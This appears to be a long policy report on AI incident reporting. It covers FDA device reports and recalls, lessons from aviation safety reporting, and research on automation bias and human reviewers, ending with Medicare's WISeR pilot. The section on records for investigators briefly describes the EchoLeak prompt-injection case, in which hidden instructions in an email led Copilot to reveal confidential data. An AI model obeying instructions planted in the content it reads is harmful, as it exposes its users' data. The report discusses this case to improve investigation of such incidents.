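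Most reports on AI devices do not mention the AI. Reuters found 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 on products on the FDA's AI list, and at least 115 (8%) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Reports that do concern the algorithm can be hard to interpret. At least 16 claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm, but it declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

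### Recalls and missing clinical tests

A recall is stronger evidence of a problem than a report, because the company has accepted that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for 182 recalls in total. Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route.

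Lee and colleagues also checked whether the FDA's public summaries mentioned any clinical validation. After adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the year and the medical specialty, they found the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose summaries mentioned none (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

Ren and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but their evidence is less conclusive. Companies had recalled 17 of the 218 devices without a clinical study (7.8%) and 13 of the 505 with one (2.6%). Much of this difference disappeared after the researchers accounted for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but the uncertainty around each estimate was far larger than the gap between them.

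The type of product seems to matter more. Companies had recalled 12% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2% of software-only products. Software may be safer because it has no parts to break. But a company can also correct an algorithm in a routine update without calling it a recall, and Lee and colleagues could not count such updates.

The studies give hospitals a reason to prefer clinically tested products, but they do not prove that testing prevents recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' sample but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The companies may also sell more units and hear about more faults, in which case some of their recalls would be a sign that monitoring works.

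### Why AI errors escape

A patient who starts itching two days after the last tablet has a new, unpleasant symptom and can say when it began. But the effects of a missed diagnosis, such as a case of sepsis that the hypothetical hospital's alert fails to flag, look like the disease the patient already had.

Several things would have to happen before a missed case was reported. Suppose staff suspect a late diagnosis in half of the hospital's 50 missed cases, realise in half of those that the alert should have fired, and report one in five of those. The regulator would receive two or three reports a year about a system that misses a quarter of sepsis cases. The reports might not mention that the patients had no fever, because nobody at the hospital would yet know this mattered.

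Staff may also not know that AI was involved, because it can be one component of an ultrasound scanner or of the hospital's record software. Even when someone files a report, the standard names for types of device do not identify AI. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists other obstacles that affect all devices: staff do not connect the harm with the device, do not know how to report it, or work in places where reporting is uncommon.

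Software has one advantage over drugs in that a hospital can run a patient's stored data through it a second time. The FDA learned a great deal from a similar test, when patients restarted cetirizine and stopped again. In one American report, a program that assesses blood flow to the heart had given reassuring values of 0.83 and 0.92 for a patient who had had a heart attack. A second analysis gave less than 0.50 and 0.74, and the patient needed an emergency procedure. But a hospital can repeat the original calculation only if somebody has kept the data and the software version that processed them.

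Software updates also make pooled reports harder to interpret. A cetirizine tablet contains the same drug as in 1995, but 44.9% of the radiology AI devices in one analysis had received new software versions, according to *From model failure to system harm* (2026). Suppose the product in the earlier example were a program instead of a drug. Of the 900 reports about its old version, 2 might be relevant, compared with 18 of the 100 about its new version. The combined ratio would still be 10, but the ratio would be about 1 for the old version and 90 for the new one. Investigators who could not separate the versions might blame the whole product for a fault introduced in the last update.

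The ratio also requires a suitable comparison group. Itching might follow almost any drug, so other drugs provide a reasonable background rate. But only a system that identifies microbes can misidentify one, so its ratio for that error would be enormous in a database full of mammography machines and glucose monitors, even if it were the best product of its kind.

Some faults appear only across many cases. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. That is not necessarily a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the device gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong, but none of the 70 healthy patients has an incident to report. A doctor looking at one patient's record also cannot see bias, such as the hypothetical alert's higher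 miss rate for older patients.

Better reporting forms would help with missing dates, versions and locations, but a report of an individual event still could not show a difference between groups. The forms also would not show how many patients hospitals use each product on. *From model failure to system harm* notes that the research still offers no single estimate of AI-related harm that accounts for usage.

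### What a hospital could report instead

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA updates every three months when they substantially change the training data or the conditions of use. They also suggest performance updates that include results for different groups of patients. These updates would suit AI devices much better than waiting for injuries. But manufacturers often do not know which patients turned out to be ill, so they would need figures from hospitals.

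The hypothetical hospital could send the provider and the regulator a short report every quarter:

| | Specimen report on a sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Software | Version 3.2, threshold 60, no changes this quarter |
| Patients scored | 2,500 |
| Diagnosed sepsis cases | 50 |
| Cases missed | 12 of 50 |
| By age | 75 and over: 5 of 12. Under 75: 7 of 38 |
| By temperature | No fever: 6 of 10. Fever: 6 of 40 |
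| False alarms | 240 of 2,450 patients without sepsis |
| How staff found the cases | Review of all discharge diagnoses and intensive care transfers |

A single hospital sees too few older patients with sepsis in a quarter to measure the gap in miss rates between the age groups. But if 40 similar hospitals sent in the same table, the regulator would have about 500 older patients with sepsis and 1,500 younger ones each quarter. That is enough to estimate a miss rate of 40% in the older group to within about four percentage points, and one of 20% in the younger group to within about two. Three months of pooled data would therefore show a gap that one hospital might overlook for years.

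The regulator could also compare versions. If the miss rate among patients without a fever rose from 60% to 75% at most of the hospitals after an update, the provider would have a specific fault to look for, even if nobody had filed an incident report.

Someone would have to confirm the diagnoses, and hospitals would need a common definition of sepsis and of a missed case. A simple league table would also make hospitals that review their records carefully look worse, because they find more misses. The last row of the specimen report is there partly for this reason. Regulators could check that row by reviewing a random sample of records from each hospital, including those of patients whom nobody had diagnosed.

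Quarterly figures would reveal a sudden failure too late. If a monitoring system stops sending emergency alerts, the hospital should report it that day, since one clear case may be enough to show that other hospitals are in danger. Such a report depends on a nurse or technician being willing to describe what happened, including any part she or a colleague played.

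## How aviation protects reporters and investigates independently

A nurse who reports that she trusted a faulty alert may give her employer a reason to discipline her. Pilots and mechanics run the same risk when they report their own mistakes, and aviation authorities have spent 50 years trying to reduce it. These authorities gather safety information through three separate channels.

| | Confidential report | Mandatory report | Accident investigation |
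|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Anyone who sees or causes a hazard | Staff and companies, for events on a legal list | An independent investigating body |
| Who gets the information | A third party that cannot punish | The employer and the regulator | The investigators, then the public |
| Main use | Learning from honest mistakes and near misses | Tracking known types of event | Finding causes and recommending changes |
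| Main weakness | Nobody has to act on it | Staff must trust their employer | It usually starts after harm |

Pilots will more readily admit a mistake to someone who cannot suspend their licence. But a regulator needs names, dates and aircraft numbers before it can ground any aircraft. Investigators may have to conclude that a regulator approved a bad design, and few people would believe their findings if they worked for that regulator.

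### A report to NASA

The American confidential reporting system grew out of a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

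The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a voluntary reporting programme. It decided that people would report more if another agency handled the reports, so it pays NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976.

In one recent report, a private pilot on the California coast described calling air traffic control at least four times without an answer, descending to stay below controlled airspace, and then straying half a mile into it for about a minute. The pilot blamed a lapse of attention, the decision to fly under the airspace instead of over it, and poor radio reception, and suggested putting a transmitter on a nearby ridge. A file on the violation might have left out these causes and the suggested fix.

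The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. According to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read the report within five working days and look for urgent hazards. The analysts are typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, and they may phone the reporter with questions. They then delete everything that could identify anyone, return the date-stamped strip to the reporter and keep no copy. The reports they select for fuller analysis go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

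The strip becomes valuable if the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from radar. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises not to use the report itself against anyone. The agency can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot sent the report within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The promise does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. If a report describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the name attached.

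The waiver binds only the FAA, so an airline that learns of a mistake from another source can still dismiss the pilot. The waiver also influences what people report. A pilot who suspects that radar recorded his mistake has a stronger reason to report than a mechanic who notices a badly designed checklist. Of the 11,992 reports received in June 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 5,792 and mechanics sent 289, according to NASA ASRS's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). As with drug reports, these counts cannot show how common each kind of error is.

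The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and has now received more than 2.3 million in total. When analysts see a hazard that an organisation could fix, they send it an alert. They sent 35 alerts in June, about one for every 340 reports received. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of edited reports.

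NASA does not verify the reports and cannot order anyone to act on them. In the August 2026 newsletter, an air traffic controller describes a small aircraft on a collision course with a jet approaching Teterboro, New Jersey, and adds, "Controllers have been screaming about this for years." Near Washington's Reagan airport, airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times in just over three years. These encounters were already on record, but investigators counted them only after a collision there killed 67 people in January 2025.

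### Mandatory reports and just culture

In the European Union, aviation staff must report many near misses. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) gives pilots, engineers, controllers and others 72 hours to report events on an official list, usually to their employer. The employer has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send a first analysis within 30 days and should normally finish the analysis within three months. Article 73 of the AI Act, by comparison, requires no report when somebody catches an AI system's error before it does harm.

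An employer that receives a report usually knows who wrote it, so the European system relies on just culture rather than anonymity. Under just culture, people who report honest mistakes are not punished, but gross negligence and wilful acts still are. The regulation protects staff from their employers as well as from the state. Imibo's *European Union Regulations* quotes the exceptions, which cover wilful misconduct and a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

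An engineer who reports that he forgot to refit a panel at the end of a double shift should be safe from punishment, but one who signs for an inspection he never carried out probably is not. It is harder to judge an engineer who skipped a check because everyone on that shift skipped it. His employer may call this negligence, but a safety manager needs to know about the habit.

The European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years and found that reports had increased in number and quality, but it also found difficulties in applying just culture. The increase suggests that a legal duty to report can coexist with some protection for the people who must report, though it does not prove that flying became safer.

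### Investigators who cannot punish anyone

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American aviation accidents and is independent of the FAA. Its proceedings have no opposing sides and do not determine blame or liability, under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*. The U.S. Code bars the Board's reports from lawsuits for damages. It also allows a party to obtain a cockpit recording only if a judge reviews it in private and decides that the party cannot get a fair trial without it. Injured passengers can still use other evidence, including the facts that investigators collect.

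Airlines, unions and manufacturers help gather facts, because they understand the aircraft and hold much of the data. The Board writes the analysis itself. It then discusses the draft report in public, as it did on 27 January 2026 for the Washington collision almost a year earlier (Homendy (2026)).

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* made new recommendations and repeated several old ones, including some to the FAA.

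Other countries' investigators often publish late or not at all. According to Flight Safety Foundation figures reported in Airways, investigators had published final reports for only about 58% of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, and for 41% of the fatal ones. Some of the recent investigations were presumably still under way.

### From a brief drop to a worldwide order

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly pitched down. The plane lost about 100 feet before the autopilot corrected the descent, and 22 people suffered minor injuries.

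| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | The aircraft diverts to Tampa, and the NTSB learns of the incident |
| 31 October | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 28 November | Airbus alerts airlines, and European and American regulators issue emergency orders |
| 29 November | The European order takes effect |
| 8 July 2026 | The European regulator issues a clearer version |

Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026) reproduces the NTSB's preliminary account. Investigators sent the two flight recorders to the NTSB's laboratory. They sent the computers that control the aircraft's elevators and ailerons to Thales in France, where NTSB staff attended the examination. Airbus meanwhile assessed the design and identified the computers' software as a possible contributor. Intense solar radiation could apparently corrupt data that the flight controls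 needed, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency says a software update had introduced this weakness.

In the worst case, the fault could have moved the elevators sharply enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines therefore had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, though they could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) permitted an earlier version as the replacement. In the United States, about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft covered might need the work, which would take roughly three hours' labour each, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). Soon fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 aircraft worldwide still needed it (FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus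 ELAC Issue*).

Regulators issued a binding order 29 days after the incident, without waiting for the NTSB, whose investigation was still open in January 2026. They could move quickly because the aircraft carried recorders, the faulty computers had known part numbers, and the authorities knew who operated every A320. The repair was also cheap, and nobody could have overlooked a drop that injured 22 people. But the regulators depended on Airbus to recognise and admit a fault in its own product.

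### What Boeing left out

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

The US House transportation committee's 2020 final report and Boeing's later admissions to prosecutors show how much the company knew before the first crash.

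| Year | What people at Boeing knew | What they told others |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS misfired in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic | Boeing withheld the result from the FAA and airlines |
| 2016 | MCAS had become much more powerful and now worked at low speed | The FAA group responsible for pilot training did not know, and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual |
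| 2017 | A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft | Boeing told the FAA and airlines after the first crash |

On 28 October 2018, MCAS activated wrongly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew switched off the motor MCAS was using and landed safely. They did not record in the log that they had done this, or that a stall warning had sounded for most of the flight. The next morning, the same aircraft took off with another crew and crashed, killing all 189 people on board. As with TWA 514, an earlier crew had survived the hazard, but the crew that crashed had not heard enough about it.

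The FAA issued an emergency order nine days after the crash, faster than in the A320 case. The order reminded pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser, but it did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the software to airlines a few days later. That month, an American captain wrote in a report to ASRS that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the type within days.

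Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots would react, the missing information in the manuals, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the incomplete log entry. The House committee also blamed the FAA, which had delegated much of its safety work to Boeing employees. Ethiopia's investigators concluded in 2022 that MCAS had caused the second crash. Their American and French counterparts agreed that it was a main cause but objected that the report included too little about the crew's actions.

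Just culture would not have drawn this information out of Boeing. It encourages people to admit slips, but several people at Boeing had commercial reasons to keep quiet, including the cost of extra pilot training. Much of the evidence came from internal messages that prosecutors and Congress obtained. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him. A system that protects honest reporters therefore also needs an authority that can search a company's files and punish the company.

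### What would transfer to AI

Near-miss reports are the main reason to copy aviation. Suppose the alert at the hypothetical hospital misses 50 sepsis patients a year. Doctors notice 45 of them in time to treat them, and the other five suffer serious harm. A rule that covers only serious harm would produce at most five reports a year. Near-miss reports could add as many as 45 more, each with the same information about age and fever, if staff realised the alert should have fired. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI.

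The effect of such reports on safety is harder to measure. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, credit the American system with contributing to a 95% fall in commercial aviation deaths over two decades. But aircraft, training and warning systems also improved in that period, and NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

Organisations that use AI lack several features of aviation. The FAA can offer leniency in exchange for a report because pilots need its licence. Doctors and nurses have licences too, but recruiters and loan officers do not, and they mostly fear losing their jobs. For them, the European rule that restrains employers would probably work better than the American waiver.

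Aviation also uses more uniform equipment. Airlines fly thousands of A320s with the same computers, whereas two hospitals may run the same sepsis alert with different thresholds and laboratory data. A fix for one hospital might do little for the other. This matters less when a provider sells one unmodified model to many customers, because a fault in the model then affects all of them.

Victims also need evidence. Passengers from the JetBlue flight have sued Airbus, according to AeroXplorer's *JetBlue Passengers Sue Airbus Over Terrifying Mid-Air Software Glitch*, and they can prove without quoting an NTSB report that the aircraft dropped. The self-employed carpenter whom the bank wrongly refused has no such visible event as evidence, and the bank's own incident report might be the only proof that its system misjudged people with irregular pay. A law for AI could resolve most of this conflict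 by protecting what employees say in their reports while letting courts see the logs and error counts.

Companies that use AI also have more to gain from secrecy than airlines do. An airline cannot hide a crash, and a crash frightens every airline's customers, so competitors have a reason to share warnings. A bank can hide a faulty loan system much more easily, and admitting to it may send customers to a rival with the same fault. Gupta and colleagues describe financial firms reporting trading incidents to regulators in confidence, partly to protect their intellectual property and partly to avoid a market panic. Avoiding panic is a legitimate reason for confidentiality about a trading system, but it hardly applies to a tool that screens job applicants.

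### Records for investigators

AI systems also lack a common equivalent of the flight recorder. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes what providers and deployers should record about AI agents.

| | Include in the incident report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant log extracts without personal data | Complete inputs, outputs and written reasoning, with times and anonymised user identifiers |
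| System | Exact version, non-sensitive settings and links to public documentation | Details of training and tests, and a log of changes in each version |
| Tools, such as a browser | Name, version and what the tool lets the agent do | What the agent attempted, what the tool returned and any errors |

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for investigation with EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Security researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem. Outsiders cannot tell from public information whether the assistant mistook the instructions for a genuine request or recognised them as hostile and complied anyway. Those two failures might need different remedies. After a severe incident, they would let investigators rerun the same version of the system under secure conditions.

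Whether an investigation is possible could depend on how long companies keep these records. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period, which companies would extend for riskier uses or when an investigation begins. They cite Anthropic's standard 30 days as an example of existing practice. The hypothetical hospital misses about four sepsis patients in 30 days, too few to reveal a pattern by age. The six months that the AI Act will require of deployers would cover about 25 missed patients. Keeping records longer also means holding more patients' private details, so the hospital might keep full records of missed cases and only scores and outcomes for everyone else.

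System logs would not have exposed Boeing's decision to leave MCAS out of the manual. Sidhu and colleagues want organisations to also preserve records of design changes, documented safeguards and who approved them. Employees who know that such records are false or missing need protection too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends protections for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm from the most capable AI models.

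Gupta and colleagues propose an aircraft-style black box for AI used in financial trading. After an incident, it would preserve the system's decision logic, any unusual inputs and every human override. Regulators would pool the significant cases in a partly public database, omitting dates to protect the firms involved. Without dates, outsiders would find it harder to see that a fault began with a software update, as the A320's did. So far the researchers have tested the database only on 2,999 synthetic incidents.

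Their idea of recording overrides would be useful beyond finance. If the hospital's software recorded each time a doctor treated a patient for sepsis without an alert, the hospital would have a list of near misses that did not depend on anyone's willingness to report them.

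## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

A record of overrides shows how often reviewers disagree with a system, but not how often they are right when they disagree. To judge a reviewer, a hospital needs to know both the correction rate, which is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the wrong-override rate, which is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones.

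Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer checks every case, corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs.

| | System alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| System's errors that remain | 500 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 0 | 190 |
| Total errors | 500 | 390 |

Review lowers the error rate only from 5% to 3.9%, even though the reviewer catches 60% of the system's errors, because 190 of the reviewer's 490 overrides were mistakes. A manager who counted only overrides would miss these mistakes and consider the reviewer diligent.

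If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the correction rate and *w* the wrong-override rate, review reduces the number of errors only when:

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

This reviewer adds as many errors as they correct when the system is wrong about 3.2% of the time. If the provider improves the system until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 60 errors and adds 198, leaving 238 errors, compared with 100 without review. This calculation gives all errors equal weight, but they are rarely equally serious. If a wrong override leads to an unnecessary blood test and an uncorrected error may kill a patient, the hospital should accept far more than 190 wrong overrides.

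Reviewers also cannot correct errors in cases they never see. A nurse, however careful, will correct almost none of the hospital alert's missed sepsis cases.

### Following wrong advice

In an experiment, researchers know the right answers and decide when the advice will be wrong, so they can measure both rates. They have mostly looked for automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should have corrected it using their own judgement or the evidence.

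In a well-known 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look, and showed them a grade for each one that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen these grades themselves. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Errors in 40 mammograms |
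|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% | about 15 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% | about 14 |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% | about 11.5 |

The last column follows from the other two. Someone who copied all of the fake system's suggestions would have made 12 errors. Two of the three groups did worse than that, and the very experienced readers did only slightly better. Experience more than doubled the correction rate but hardly affected how often readers got a case wrong when the suggestion was right. Some of those disagreements may have been reasonable, because radiologists often differ by a grade.

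The study compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues included such a baseline in a study the same year, in which 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed the cause of breathing failure in written cases. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model, such as one that gave pneumonia as the cause whenever the patient was 80 or older, lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points.

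Advice from language models can have a similar effect, even on doctors who have learned about its faults. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and let them consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its answers critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance even though the trial was small. If the errors affected only the three cases where they were planted, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

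Recruiters' decisions may be even easier to influence. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job applicants of different races with similar qualifications. People who had no AI advice, or advice without a racial preference, chose applicants from each group at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants chose that group in up to 90% of cases. An applicant's merits are harder to verify than a diagnosis, so a reviewer has little evidence to weigh against the recommendation.

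Reviewers did better in a study by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led experts to abandon an initially correct estimate at a rate of 7%, but their accuracy improved overall. Because each expert had first answered alone, the researchers could distinguish errors caused by the AI from those the expert would have made anyway.

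Reviewers can also trust a system too little. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 made little use of its advice. They scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and about 92% for GPT-4 alone.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments of this kind. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the break-even formula, in which a reviewer who is worse than the system at telling right answers from wrong ones adds errors by intervening. That is a problem for laws that rely on human review, because organisations usually buy a system expecting it to outperform their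 staff.

A hospital can't assume that its own reviewers would correct errors at the rates found in these experiments. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues made half of the recommendations wrong. If a real system errs once in 50 cases, its users have less reason to stay alert, so their correction rate could be lower. But having a patient to examine or fearing a lawsuit, both absent from these studies, might make doctors more careful.

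### Correcting discrimination

One purpose of the human oversight rules in the AI Act is to prevent discrimination. In a study published in 2025, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers do this. They recruited 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some participants received recommendations from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from one designed to be fair.

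The professionals followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, the final decisions showed less gender bias, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In interviews afterwards, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and many wanted guidance on when to override the system.

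Reviewers can approve discriminatory recommendations without any bad motive. A recommendation to hire one man over one woman can look sensible, and the discrimination appears only when someone counts many decisions. Suppose a system recommends 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. A reviewer who sees no pattern but reverses a random tenth of the system's decisions in each group will approve 58 men and 42 women. The reviewer has changed 20 decisions but narrowed the gap only from 20 percentage points to 16.

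### Losing the skill to disagree

Reviewers who rely on a system for long enough may lose some of the skill they need to correct it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to highlight polyps on the screen. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

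The 95% interval for the drop is about 2 to 10 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which makes the result more worrying than it would be for trainees.

The study was observational, and the doctors were much busier in the second period. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with the AI, up from 795 in the first period, so haste or tiredness could account for part of the decline. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become used to a highlighted box and started looking less actively, which might be easier to reverse. Either problem could lead a doctor to miss a polyp that the AI fails to highlight.

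### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that results like these undermine a large body of law. Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found that they depend on oversight that, according to the evidence, people mostly can't provide. Green also concluded that the rules make matters worse, because having a human in the process legitimises systems that an agency could not otherwise defend.

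Suppose an agency is considering a system that would make 500 errors in 10,000 cases, which its lawyers say is too many. Someone proposes adding a human reviewer. If the agency assumes that the reviewer will catch 95% of the errors and add none, it expects 25 errors and buys the system. With the reviewer in the first example, it would get 390. If its staff would have made 300 errors without the system, relying on the reviewer would have led the agency to a worse result than not buying the system.

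Green also argued that oversight shifts blame from the people who chose or built a system to the person who failed to correct it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Its software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. American accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for lacking adequate ways to counter the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

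Green's opponents can point to a real workplace where people did catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused software to show staff some wrong risk scores. The staff did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the wrong scores. They had listened to the caller and could look up the family's history, so they had other information to check the score against. In many of the laboratory tasks, reviewers had little information beyond what the system had.

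Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that correcting errors is only one of the jobs a person might do. A human may also be there to give reasons, to treat an applicant with respect, or to take responsibility. A bank officer who corrects few errors might still be valuable to a loan applicant who wants someone to listen to her. But agencies usually defend the reviewer as a safeguard against mistakes, as the Home Office did for police face search and Britain's welfare department did for its fraud model.

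A third reply, which Johann Laux proposed in work on the AI Act, is that reviewers are fallible, so institutions should keep checking them. Green's remedy is similar. Before using a system, an agency would have to produce evidence that its reviewers can oversee it effectively, and the public could object. The main disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof when nobody has measured the reviewers' performance. Given the experimental evidence, the burden should probably fall on whoever cites human review as the reason a system is safe.

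### Medicare's pilot in six states

Medicare is the American public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Since January 2026 it has run a pilot in which private companies use AI to assess requests for treatment. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers care that officials consider prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections into the spine. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* cites an estimate that the pilot would affect 207,500 people in its first year.

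A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient, or treat first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Under the rules in *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, software may approve a request without human involvement, but only a clinician may refuse one. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician.

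Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington state, cites this rule in its defence. "No patient is denied care by an algorithm," it writes in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*. That may be true, but it doesn't show how often clinicians disagree with the software, and a clinician's signature alone is weak evidence that they thought about the request. A 2023 ProPublica investigation, cited by KFF Health News, found that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each payment request over two months. Cigna replied that it does not use AI to deny claims and that the process was simple software for speeding up payments.

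### The Texas figures

Two percentages from Texas appear to measure human review. About 62% of requests were approved at first, and 84% after a physician's review. Out of every 1,000 requests, 620 were approved at first and 220 of the other 380 were approved later. On these figures, review reversed 58% of the initial non-approvals.

People have read them in different ways, so their origin matters. They come from the Washington Post, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, cited them in its March 2026 complaint against CMS, according to the sleep medicine association AASM. They are therefore older than the government records that EFF obtained through the lawsuit. They also do not come from the warning letters in the October release, because CMS sent those to the companies for New Jersey, Arizona, Washington and Ohio, and Texas has a different company, Cohere Health.

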